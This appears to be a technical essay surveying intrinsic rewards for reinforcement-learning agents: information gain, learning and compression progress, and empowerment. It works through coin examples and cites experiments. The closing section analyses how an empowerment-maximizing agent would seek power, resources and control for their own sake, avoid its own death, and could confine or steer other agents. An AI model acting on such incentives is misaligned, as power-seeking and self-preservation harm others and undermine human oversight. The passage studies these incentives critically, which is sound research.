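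The gain from a single observation can be a poor guide to what the agent knows. Suppose the first toss was heads:

| Second toss | Probability | Belief that the coin favors heads | Gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.9 → 0.988 | 0.096 |
| Tails | 0.18 | 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.737 |

The average gain is the 0.211 bits from the earlier table. An agent that sees heads and then tails, however, has collected 1.268 bits and knows no more than when it started. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) points out that gains are additive only in expectation. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, the sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the distance between the agent's current and original beliefs went up and down.

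### The ceiling

In expectation, the agent can't earn more than the entropy of its prior, however long it runs and whatever it does. The proof takes a few lines. Let H₀ be the entropy of the agent's beliefs at the start and Hₜ their entropy after *t* observations. The expected gain from each observation is the expected drop from one entropy to the next. When we add up the drops over *T* observations, the intermediate terms cancel:

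(H₀ − E[H₁]) + (E[H₁] − E[H₂]) + … + (E[H*ₜ*₋₁] − E[H*ₜ*]) = H₀ − E[H*ₜ*], with *t* = *T*

The entropy of a list of hypotheses can't be negative, so the total is at most H₀. For the loaded coin H₀ is 1 bit, and the agent gets most of it quickly:

| Tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected total gain (bits) | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.862 | 0.957 | 0.997 |

A thousand tosses of the same coin would give a surprisal-rewarded agent 470 bits.

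So the reward satiates, meaning that it shrinks toward zero, but the agent doesn't necessarily stop. After ten tosses, about 0.003 bits remain, and an agent with no other reward and no penalty for acting would keep tossing to get them. If tosses carry a penalty, or if the agent also has a task to do, the remaining gain soon becomes too small to matter. The ceiling on total gain also limits how much an agent could benefit from more time or equipment.

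An agent can consider many hypotheses and still have little information to gain about which is true. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once or never. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to the first tick, 1/8 to the second, and so on. This prior covers infinitely many hypotheses but has an entropy of only 2 bits. At startup the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display running, with digits and colors that follow a random rule the agent already knows.

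An agent rewarded for surprisal always chooses play. An agent rewarded for information gain always inspects if it discounts later rewards at all. Without discounting, it is indifferent, because both modes lead to the same 2 bits of information. In play mode, the agent either hears the alarm or sits through a long silence, which makes it nearly certain that no alarm is coming, though a very late alarm remains possible after any finite wait. An agent that stays in play mode can therefore approach 2 bits without getting the definite answer that inspecting provides.

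The logarithm in the formula also matters, because a seemingly similar measure of how much beliefs changed can favor learning in more steps over learning more. Viteri and colleagues compare learning four unknown bits at once with learning three of them one at a time and permanently losing the fourth. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the single large update earns 1.875 and the three small ones earn 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn less.

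### When there is always more to learn

The ceiling on total information gain disappears if the prior has infinite entropy. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Specifying such a number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Sun and colleagues show that the expected total gain then grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. Each doubling of the tosses adds roughly half a bit, so the reward per toss shrinks but the total grows without limit. An agent with no better source of reward could keep tossing the coin indefinitely to refine its estimate.

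*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the expected information gain tends to zero even when the hypotheses are continuous functions and the observations are noisy. The proof assumes conditions that let the agent's beliefs converge to the truth. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how soon the reward becomes negligible.

Even discounting may not keep an agent's expected total reward finite if new things to learn become available fast enough. Sun and colleagues imagine an endless row of slot machines, in which machine *n* has *n* possible outcomes and its first pull yields a reward of about log *n*. If the number of available machines grows quickly enough, the expected discounted total is infinite. They conclude that the reward is well defined only if the environment's information content, or its growth rate, is bounded.

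A changing environment works in a similar way. If someone swaps the loaded coin for a newly loaded one every hundred tosses, each swap gives the agent another bit to learn. The agent earns at most 0.01 bits per toss on average, but it can keep earning reward as long as the swaps continue.

### The hypotheses determine the question

In the last example, I assumed that the agent's hypotheses are about how each coin is loaded, but they could instead be about how the swapping works in general. If the agent already knows how the swapping works, the loading of any one coin is just noise, and it gains nothing by finding it out.

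The choice of hypotheses can also turn noise into something to learn. If each hypothesis about the fair coin is a complete list of its next thousand tosses, every toss rules out half of the remaining lists and yields a full bit. The total gain is still bounded by the prior's entropy, but that entropy is 1,000 bits, so the agent behaves just like one rewarded for surprisal. Protection against the noisy television therefore comes from hypotheses about the rules behind the observations rather than about every individual outcome.

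An agent's hypotheses can also leave things out. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions depend on an unknown number only through its sign, so the agent can learn only whether the number is positive or negative, however long it experiments. The universal knowledge-seeking agent is an idealized agent at the other extreme, with hypotheses that cover every computable environment.

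A designer can also reward an agent only for progress on a single question. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) trains agents to identify the correct hypothesis from data they choose to collect. When the number of steps is fixed, the agent receives a reward only at the end, equal to the highest probability that its final beliefs assign to any hypothesis. In another version, the agent decides when to stop and receives a penalty for each step.

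For the loaded coin, the first reward averages 0.9 after one toss, 0.9 after two and 0.972 after three. As in the one-dollar bet, the second toss adds nothing on average. An agent with a named question also has no reason to study anything else unless it helps answer that question. An agent rewarded for information about everything goes wherever it can collect the most bits, and a bit about a cure for a disease earns the same reward as a bit about the arrangement of pebbles on a beach.

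### From Lindley to VIME

The measure of information gain is older than reinforcement learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to compare experiments by how much someone with a given prior could expect to learn from them. He applied the measure to designing experiments whose purpose was "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision.

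Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, based a learning agent's reward on information gain. The agent kept a table of how often each action in each state had led to each next state. Its reward was the change in these estimated frequencies after each step, which the researchers measured in three ways. None is the exact Bayesian information gain, but all shrink in inverse proportion to the number of times the agent has tried the action.

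Their larger test had 100 states. Actions had fixed results in 99 of them, and in the other state every action led to a random one of the 100. The agent learned to go straight to the random state, which contained nearly all there was to learn. The true transition probabilities had a total entropy of 460.5. The agent needed 26 million steps to bring its estimate up to 459, compared with 1.6 billion for random exploration. In a smaller test with ten states, random exploration was well ahead for the first few thousand steps, because the curious agent took a while to discover where the reward was.

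The random state resembles a noisy television. Its reward kept shrinking, but the agent never had a reason to leave it for good because the other states gave no reward.

Psychologists and neuroscientists call the same quantity Bayesian surprise. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) defines an observation as surprising only if it substantially changes the observer's beliefs, however rare it is. An earlier paper by Itti and Baldi reports that this measure best characterized what drew people's gaze in natural video. In the experiment with the random region, novelty better predicted which disk people chose to click, but that choice may well depend on different things than where people look from moment to moment. Researchers have since also used Bayesian surprise to direct automated science.

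Exact beliefs can't be computed for a neural network with thousands of weights, because Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible setting of them. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the exact posterior with a simple approximation, in which the world model stores a mean and a variance for each weight and treats the weights as independent. For each observation, the program calculates how far that observation would shift these means and variances, and adds the resulting divergence to the extrinsic reward.

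"VIME: Variational Information Maximizing Exploration" tested its method on simulated control tasks with rare rewards. In one task, a two-legged "cheetah" earned a reward only after moving five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached this goal, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. VIME agents reached it in most cases. In a harder task, a swimming robot had to learn to move before it could collect anything, and VIME produced coordinated movement without any reward from the task.

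Normalizing the gains partly removes the satiation. Houthooft and colleagues divide each gain by a typical value from recent trajectories (an average of medians), so the agent responds to relative differences. They argue that this has the same effect, because the variation in the gains vanishes once the model has learned everything. But if all the gains shrink by a factor of a thousand, dividing by a typical gain restores them to their former size. The bound on total information gain therefore doesn't apply to the reward the VIME agent receives.

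### How noise gets back in

The exact information-gain formula gives no reward for noise that the agent already understands. This protection depends on the agent's beliefs being right, and it can fail in at least two ways.

The first is a set of hypotheses that doesn't include the truth. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, but the coin is in fact fair. Each head moves its beliefs one step toward "favors heads" and each tail moves them one step back. Heads and tails are equally common, so the agent repeatedly gains and loses confidence, and it is rewarded for information gain at every step. Over 1,000 tosses these gains add up to about 39 bits on average, even though the question has only 1 bit of entropy. An agent that plans using its own forecasts may still leave while it is confident, because it then expects to gain little, but an agent trained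 on the rewards it has received has more reason to stay.

A second problem is a posterior that stays too wide. In VIME, the part of the reward that comes from a weight's mean is roughly proportional to the weight's variance times the square of the push from the new observation. Random observations keep pushing the weights. With exact beliefs, the variance falls as evidence accumulates, so the pushes stop mattering. But VIME refits its network to a pool of recent observations, limited to 100,000 in most of the tasks, so its variances need not keep falling once the pool is full. Dividing by a typical gain could then magnify the remaining reward. None of the tasks included a noisy television or a similar source of random observations, so the experiments don't show how serious this problem would be.

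### Can a pretrained predictor supply the reward?

Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid explicit beliefs by using in-context learning, in which a trained sequence model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. They trained a model to predict observations in many environments where actions were random, then froze it. Given the history of a new environment, such a model can approximate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian learner. The training environments act as the prior, so the choice of environments determines what the information gain is about.

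For each observation, the program measures how well the model predicts everything that comes later, first with the observation visible and then with it hidden. The main reward is the difference between the two measurements. A second reward, based on learning progress, measures how much better the model would have predicted the observation if it had already learned from it.

The main theoretical result is that, in environments where the next state depends on the current one, no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions equals the expected information gain in every case. The proof uses a world with two states that switches between them with an unknown probability *θ* at each step. Two different priors for *θ* can share the same mean, mean square, and as many higher moments as needed. A perfect predictor then makes identical forecasts under both priors for all the predictions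 that the reward uses, so the average reward is the same. But the average irreducible noise differs, so the information gain does too.

They also worked out the expected value of the main reward. It equals the information gain, minus a term that vanishes over long histories, plus a term for whatever the observation reveals about the next state that the rules of the environment don't already explain. This last term can bring back the noisy-television problem. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin that then stays where it fell. Seeing the result lets the model predict what the agent will see when it next looks at the coin, so the formula gives a full bit of reward for every toss followed by a look, although the agent has learned nothing about how coins behave.

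The extra term disappears if each result depends only on the chosen action and some fixed hidden facts, as in a series of separate experiments. In that case, the main reward never exceeds the true gain on average, and the learning-progress reward never falls below it. The main reward approaches the true gain as the history gets longer.

All three of their test environments were of this kind. In one, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and some regions gave much noisier readings than others. During training, the agent rewarded for surprisal earned more and more reward, while the data it collected became less useful for predicting the function. The agents with the other two rewards did as well as one trained directly on the accuracy of the final predictions.

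The second environment was the code-breaking game *Mastermind*. When the feedback was accurate, the agent rewarded for surprisal performed nearly as well as possible. The experimenters then chose one color in each game that was not in the secret code and replaced it with a random color whenever the agent guessed it. With this change, the surprisal agent did worse than one that guessed at random, while the agents with the other two rewards still performed well. The third environment, in which the agent had to discover how potions transform stones, showed the same pattern when one type of stone gave random results.

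These experiments don't cover the environments to which the negative result applies, and their predictor was close to ideal. Elmoznino and colleagues show that errors in the predictor affect the rewards differently. A surprisal reward increases with every error, so the agent has a reason to look for situations where the predictor does badly. The main reward is the difference between two predictions, so errors common to both cancel and only the remaining errors distort it.

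Training the agent can make the model's remaining errors worse. The model learned from random actions, and its forecasts may be poor for the histories that a reward-maximizing agent produces, which random actions rarely would. Large general-purpose models cover more situations, but their forecasts often differ from those of an ideal Bayesian learner. Training the model and the agent together might help, but the reward would then change as the model did, which could make training unstable.

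## Rewards for learning progress and compression progress

An agent can also avoid getting stuck on the noisy television if it earns reward for improving its predictions, as in the design Schmidhuber adopted in 1991. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he writes that his earlier reward for prediction errors optimistically assumed that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. In the 1991 design, an additional network learned to forecast how much new data would change the predictor. Noise gave the predictor wildly varying targets but changed it little in the long run. The additional network could learn this, so the agent had no lasting reason to seek noise.

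### Bits saved on one observation and on the whole past

Learning progress is the improvement in the world model's prediction of an observation *x* when the model changes from *p* to *p*′:

*r* = log₂ *p*′(*x*) − log₂ *p*(*x*)

The reward is the number of bits by which the surprisal of *x* falls. It is zero for the dark screen, the fair coin and the lamp, which the agent already understands. For the loaded coin, a first toss of heads raises the forecast for heads from 0.5 to 0.82, so the reward is log₂(0.82/0.5) = 0.714 bits.

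The information gain from the same toss is only 0.531 bits. Learning progress is higher because the agent tests its new model on the toss it has just learned from. If the second toss lands tails, the forecast for tails rises from 0.18 to 0.5 and the agent receives another 1.474 bits, although its beliefs have returned to their starting point. The problem can be worse with neural networks. A network trained on one picture of static usually predicts that picture slightly better afterwards, so an agent that applies the formula to each new picture can still receive reward from noise.

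Compression progress uses more data for the test. Let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits it takes to store the agent's entire history *h* with the help of the model *p*, including the bits that describe *p* itself. The reward is the number of bits saved:

*r* = *C*(*p*, *h*) − *C*(*p*′, *h*)

The compressed size has to include the description of the model, because otherwise a model that memorized everything would seem to compress the past to nothing. In another version, Schmidhuber adds the logarithm of the model's running time, so halving the running time reduces the total as much as saving one bit.

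Suppose an agent knows nothing about the four objects and spends one bit on recording each look: dark or lit, heads or tails, switch obeyed or not. It stores 100 looks at each object, and the loaded coin happens to land heads 90 times. Then it works out the best code for each object. Leaving out the few bits that describe the new codes, it saves the following:

| Object | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Compression progress (bits) |
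| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark screen | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fair coin | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loaded coin | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| Lamp | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The agent can collect each of these rewards only once. After that, it encodes new observations with the shorter codes, so none of the four objects yields any more reward.

The number of bits saved depends on how much data the agent has stored as well as on what it learns. If the agent had worked out the loaded coin's bias after ten tosses, nine of them heads, it would have saved about 5 bits instead of 53, even though it would have learned the same fact, with an information gain of at most 1 bit. An agent can therefore raise its reward by storing more easily compressible data before its model next improves. It might even produce such data itself, for instance by encrypting a file and later decrypting it. Compression progress also has no fixed upper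 limit, unlike information gain, because the agent can save at most as many bits as it has stored, and its history keeps growing.

### The compressor and the controller

Schmidhuber's agent has two modules that run side by side. The compressor, which can also be a predictor, looks for shorter descriptions of everything the agent has observed and done. The controller is an ordinary reinforcement learner that chooses the actions. They interact in four steps:

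1. The controller acts, and the agent adds the resulting observation to its history.
2. A learning algorithm uses the history to improve the compressor.
3. The agent measures how many bits the old and the new compressor each need for the same history.
4. The difference becomes the controller's reward.

The controller can earn rewards without understanding the patterns the compressor finds. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where every red box contains a new, easily learnable pattern and every blue box contains white noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box to earn a steady reward.

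Testing a compressor takes time proportional to the length of the history, so the agent can't do it at every step. The reward may therefore arrive long after the action that produced it, which makes it hard for the controller to link the two. The reward for an activity also shrinks as the agent learns, and a good controller has to predict this decline. Schmidhuber suggests the agent could do some of the testing while it "sleeps", but the systems he had built by 2010 saved time by using only parts of their history.

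### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber also believes that a drive for compression progress explains much of human culture. He points out that Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that greatly shortens the description of falling apples, and that Einstein's theory then explained many deviations from Newton's predictions. He calls an unusually large improvement in compression a discovery. He calls something beautiful if the observer can describe it in few bits, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. A person who has just heard a song ten times in a row can't compress it any further, and a song in a completely unfamiliar style sounds like noise, so the listener should pick something in between. A joke combines familiar ideas so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts did separately. He postulates that people make and enjoy all kinds of art as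 a by-product of the same drive.

The formal part of this theory is the definition of the reward and its consequences. Given a compressor and an algorithm that improves it, compression progress is a definite number, and there is an optimal way to choose actions that maximize it, although no computer could compute those choices in finite time. The mathematics does not imply that physicists, composers or comedians maximize this number. The evidence Schmidhuber offered for that in 2008 was largely anecdotal, such as seeing himself grin in the mirror as he learned to juggle. He called for experiments to test whether people find learning most rewarding when their predictions improve fastest.

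As it stands, the claim about art is also hard to refute. Schmidhuber excludes pleasure that comes from external rewards, for example when a song reminds someone of a first kiss. Nobody can directly measure how many bits a listener needs to store a song, so a defender of the theory can attribute any preference that doesn't fit to an external reward or an unusual compressor.

### Estimating progress in practice

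Most practical versions estimate progress from recent prediction errors. Subtracting the current average error from an earlier average can show false progress when the agent moves. If an agent walks from the fair coin to the lamp, its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0 even though it has learned nothing. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues published in 2007, avoids this by measuring progress separately in different regions of the agent's possible sensations and movements. Blad and colleagues describe the method as estimating how fast the prediction error is falling within each region. The agent then has reason to leave a region once it has mastered it, or when it is making no progress there.

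Such estimates are slow and noisy. Suppose an agent already gives the right forecast of 0.9 for the loaded coin. Its squared error is 0.01 on most tosses and 0.81 on one toss in ten, for an average of 0.09. If the agent compares two successive blocks of 15 tosses, their average errors will typically differ by about 0.09 through chance alone, as much as the average error itself. To detect a real improvement of 0.01 with reasonable confidence, the agent would need about 4,600 tosses per block, whereas an ideal learner learns nearly everything about this coin in ten tosses.

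Researchers also disagree about how to treat a decline in performance. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may be sub-optimal and propose using the absolute value of the change. This would help if someone secretly swapped the coin for one loaded the other way. The agent's errors would rise, and a reward that can go negative would drive it away from the coin just when it needs to relearn it. However, absolute values stop chance differences from canceling out. For the coin the agent already understands, the absolute difference between blocks of 15 would average about 0.07, so the agent would earn reward from noise.

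Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou and colleagues proposed in September 2025, uses a second network instead of blocks. They define the noisy-TV problem by splitting each observation into a part that the next state and the action determine and a noise term that has nothing to do with how the environment works. As the noise grows, it comes to dominate any reward for prediction error. Their dynamics model predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. Their error model predicts the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made in the same situation. The reward is

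*r* = (expected log error of the previous version) − (actual log error of the current version)

When the agent watches a television, the error model learns to predict a large error, the current dynamics model makes an error about that large, and the reward averages roughly zero. Where the dynamics model has just improved, its error is smaller than predicted and the agent receives a reward.

Hou and colleagues prove that an idealized form of this reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality gives only a lower bound, so an observation with less information gain could still produce a larger reward. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed noise and averages over all the models the agent considered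 possible beforehand. The actual program averages over the recent errors of a single network, so the theorem only partly applies to it.

Because of the logarithm, cutting an error from 0.002 to 0.001 earns as much reward as cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1, so an agent could in principle keep earning reward by improving predictions that are already almost perfect. This didn't happen in the test with images of digits, where the reward for both the fixed and the random transition fell to zero after about 150 training steps.

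The method's advantage appears mainly in noisy environments. Hou and colleagues tested it in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible states. Agents using the method visited the most states when a wall showed static (1,434) and when a random picture appeared whenever the agent stood idle (1,340). Without noise, a method that scores novelty by distance in time did slightly better, with 1,276 states against about 1,269 (the latter calculated from the reported averages). The gap was wider in the car simulation without noise, where the learning-progress agent reached 76.5% of states and four of the six rival methods did better. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward gradually shrank as the agent exhausted what it could reach, then jumped when it entered a new region.

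Prediction error is an indirect sign of learning. A network's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop abruptly, or rise for a while before it falls, so an agent that relied on the error alone might leave just before a breakthrough. Blad and colleagues therefore measure change inside the network. Their 2026 measure, gradient-momentum coupling, is

*r* = (1/√*d*) Σᵢ |*g*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ|

where the sum runs over the network's *d* weights. Here *g*ᵢ is the push that the current observation gives to weight *i* during training, *m*ᵢ is a running average of recent pushes, and *s*ᵢ is a scaling factor that stops a few weights from dominating the sum.

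The loaded coin shows how this filters out noise. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten, and a model has a single weight that changes after each toss by the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) minus the forecast. If the forecast is 0.5, there are nine changes of +0.5 for every change of −0.5, and the average is +0.4. Once the forecast reaches 0.9, nine changes of +0.1 balance one of −0.9. The average is then close to zero and so is the reward, although single tosses still change the weight.

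In the experiment where an agent chose among four groups of images whose labels varied in randomness, this measure led the agent to divide its time almost evenly. The agent was no longer drawn to noise, but it didn't avoid it either. When every label was fixed and learnable, the agent started with the groups on which it was improving fastest, though overall it learned no faster than an agent that chose at random.

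The measure was more useful in a chain of rooms joined by closed doors, where the agent saw only a small area in front of it. The current view isn't enough to predict what a turn will reveal, so ICM agents kept earning reward for turning around. With six rooms, ICM had lost nearly all its advantage over an agent without curiosity. When Blad and colleagues kept ICM's networks but replaced the prediction error with their own measure, the agent still solved the task. An agent that remembered the layout could have predicted many of the views revealed by turning, so they were noise only for this learner. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish useful learning from memorization.

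### When past progress predicts future progress

These rewards measure progress after the agent has spent time and computation making it. To decide what to study next, an agent has to forecast progress, usually by assuming that it will continue where it has recently occurred. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask when this assumption is justified.

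One study considers the shortest program that reproduces both a new object and the agent's compressed history within a given running time. Allowing more time sometimes makes a much shorter program possible, and each such drop in length counts as a discovery. For two of the three distributions of objects studied, the chance of another drop depends mainly on how long ago the last one was. Each extra unit of stagnation roughly halves that chance, so ten units reduce it about a thousandfold. The size and number of earlier drops have little effect, whereas practical methods often rely on the size of the latest improvement.

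The forecast also depends on what kinds of objects the agent is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe their three distributions with a monkey at a keyboard:

- *Length prior.* The monkey types the object itself, so hidden structure is rare. If there is another discovery, the agent can expect it to save only about 2 bits.
- *Algorithmic prior.* The monkey types a program that produces the object, so objects with short programs are common. When the agent could still save up to 100 bits, another discovery is about 99 times as likely as under the length prior, and the expected savings are about 2,500 times as large.
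- *Speed prior.* Programs that take long to run are also unlikely. Any shorter description would probably have turned up already, so the expected further progress is close to zero.

An agent that follows its recent progress therefore relies on its world resembling one of these distributions more than another. The theory also involves running times far beyond what any physical computer could manage. To test it on a practical scale, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, about 2.5 billion programs, for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again predicted further progress, most strongly under the algorithmic prior, and results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in theory.

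These results concern the shortest possible programs, which real learners don't always find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suspect that a long record of progress is a better guide in richly structured domains such as biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to raise new questions.

### Do people track their progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues carried out the kind of experiment Schmidhuber had called for. They asked 382 people to guess which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. In three of the four monster families, the food depended on the monster's appearance, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, it was random. After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family each time. About half were told to learn as much as possible for a test, and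 the others could do as they liked.

The people preparing for a test spent 37% of their free guesses on the random family, more than on any other family, while the other participants spent 23% on it. Ten and colleagues then fitted models to each person's choices, using two predictors. One was the share of correct answers over the last 15 guesses with a family, and the other was learning progress, the change in that share between the earlier and later part of those guesses. A model with both predictors fitted best for more than 70% of people in each group. Among people whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families they often got wrong.

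These findings suggest that some people track their progress, and that those who do are less likely to waste time on something unlearnable. But the average weight on learning progress was close to zero in both groups, with large differences between individuals. The measure is also noisy. If the 15 guesses are split into roughly equal halves, someone who is purely guessing will typically show a difference of about 26 percentage points between them. And because people chose their own strategies, following progress may not have caused the better results of those who did it.

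Later experiments support the same conclusion. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that adults stayed longer in an environment while they were making more progress there, and that both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. The same group reported similar results in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), in which 102 four-year-olds played a touchscreen game where characters hid according to noisy but learnable patterns. The influence of novelty in both experiments fits the finding of Modirshanechi and colleagues that novelty drew people into a random region where there was little to learn.

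## Empowerment: rewards for influence over future observations

The rewards so far depend on what an agent fails to predict or manages to learn. Empowerment depends on what it could do. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, defined it as the most information an agent could send from its next *n* actions into its own sensor reading at the end of them:

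*E* = max I(*A*; *X*)

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *X* is the observation that follows the last action, and *I* is the mutual information between them. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the action sequences. Communication engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. The formula for expected information gain also uses mutual information, but between hypotheses and an observation.

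In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome *X*, so the mutual information equals the entropy of *X*. That entropy is largest when the agent chooses its action sequences so that every reachable outcome is equally likely. With *K* reachable outcomes, empowerment is therefore log₂ *K* bits.

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. From the middle, its 25 possible two-step sequences lead to 13 different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment leaves the corner, but once it reaches the middle it has no reason to go anywhere else, because the reward depends only on how many cells it could reach.

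An agent's actual behavior usually transmits less information than the maximum. An agent that starts in the middle of the grid and chooses each move at random transmits 3.54 bits, because five of the 25 sequences lead back to the start and only one leads to each of the farthest cells in a straight line. An agent that always takes two steps left transmits zero bits. Some researchers use the information that the actual policy transmits instead of the maximum, and call it effective empowerment.

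### Control without learning

An agent that understands the lamp can learn nothing more from it, but the lamp's one-step empowerment is 1 bit because the agent can make the next observation light or dark. This value doesn't fall with repeated observation. The dark screen and the two coins have zero empowerment if the agent can't influence what they show.

Noise lowers empowerment. If the lamp does the opposite of what the agent selects one time in ten, the capacity falls to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Static that the agent can't affect adds no empowerment. A button that switches a television to one of 100 channels at random gives about 0.96 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit from a noiseless lamp, because the agent controls only whether the channel changes. A noisy television therefore doesn't especially attract this kind of agent.

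An agent that maximizes empowerment has little reason to investigate its environment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, explain that the measure is not designed for exploration. An agent with high empowerment where it stands is satisfied even if it knows little about its environment, while a curious agent would not be. If the agent's world model wrongly predicts that a lever does nothing, the lever adds nothing to the agent's estimate of its empowerment, so the agent has no incentive to test it. Salge and colleagues therefore regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

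Empowerment also doesn't count any effect the agent can't perceive. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a box on the grid and calculated empowerment five steps ahead. Without a box, the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can choose among many combinations of its own position and the box's. But if the sensor doesn't register the box, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box.

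The designer's choice of sensor thus determines what the agent tries to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can gain empowerment either by moving to a place where it has more influence or by modifying its own sensors and actuators. In their example, an animal in total darkness gains empowerment if it can produce a flash that it can see, whether or not the flash is useful. By the same logic, a device that let an agent write pictures onto its own camera would increase its empowerment even if the agent could affect nothing else.

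### Estimating empowerment

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to compute a channel's capacity, repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of the action sequences until the information stops rising. It requires the outcome of each sequence, and with five actions and ten steps there are almost ten million sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too much computation for a robot to do while it is operating.

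Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced a cheaper method in 2015, which uses a lower bound:

I(*A*; *X*) ≥ H(*A*) + E[log₂ *q*(*A* | *X*)]

The function *q* is a decoder, usually a neural network, that predicts from the outcome which actions led to it. Training improves the predictions and raises the bound toward the true value. For the lamp, if the agent chooses each setting half the time, H(*A*) is 1 bit. A decoder that gives the correct setting a probability of 0.9 yields a bound of 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.85 bits, and a perfect decoder yields 1 bit. Because a poor decoder underestimates control, an agent trained on this bound may prefer places where the decoder is accurate to places where the agent has more influence.

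Approximations also differ in whether the agent must commit to its actions in advance. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) classes Mohamed and Rezende's version as open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence at the start. In 2016, Karol Gregor and colleagues proposed two closed-loop versions, in which the agent can react along the way. Their method, Variational Intrinsic Control, gives the agent a set of options, or ways of behaving, and rewards it when the option it followed can be inferred from the final state. Later programs learn skills in much the same way. The reward makes the skills easy to tell apart but doesn't make them useful, and Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proved in 2022 that such methods do not learn an optimal skill for every possible task.

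### Power-seeking written into the reward

Power is at best a means to most goals, but an agent that maximizes empowerment seeks options for their own sake. Klyubin and colleagues, who invented the measure, suggest that someone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions "leading to higher status, more power, money and control". They also assume that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, so its empowerment is then zero and it has a reason to survive. This agent would avoid death regardless of what followed, while the curious game-players in the study by Burda and colleagues avoided it only because a game over led to a familiar screen.

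Empowerment is narrower than power in the everyday sense because it covers only the next *n* steps. In a maze of 100 cells, one-step empowerment depended only on the walls around each cell and ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was highest in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent that looks only two steps ahead places no value on a key it can't use until the fifth step, and it ignores a predator ten steps away. A reinforcement learner that adds up its empowerment over time can plan further ahead, for example by crossing a long corridor to reach a large hall.

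The reward at any one moment also has a ceiling. With a horizon of *n* steps, an agent with five actions can receive at most *n* log₂ 5 bits. For two steps, the ceiling is 4.64 bits, and once all 25 action sequences lead to different observations, the agent has reached it and can't increase the reward by gaining more resources. With a horizon of hundreds of steps, the ceiling is probably too high to limit the agent's pursuit of resources in practice.

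The formula doesn't include anyone else's options, so other agents matter only through their effect on what the agent can control. The pushable box adds just as much to the agent's empowerment if it belongs to someone who needs it left where it is. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another whose behavior it can't predict accurately. In simulations, agents therefore kept out of each other's way. That result is welcome, but locking the other agent in a room would remove the same noise, and a person who obeyed the agent's signals would add to its options as the box does.

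### Maximizing people's empowerment instead

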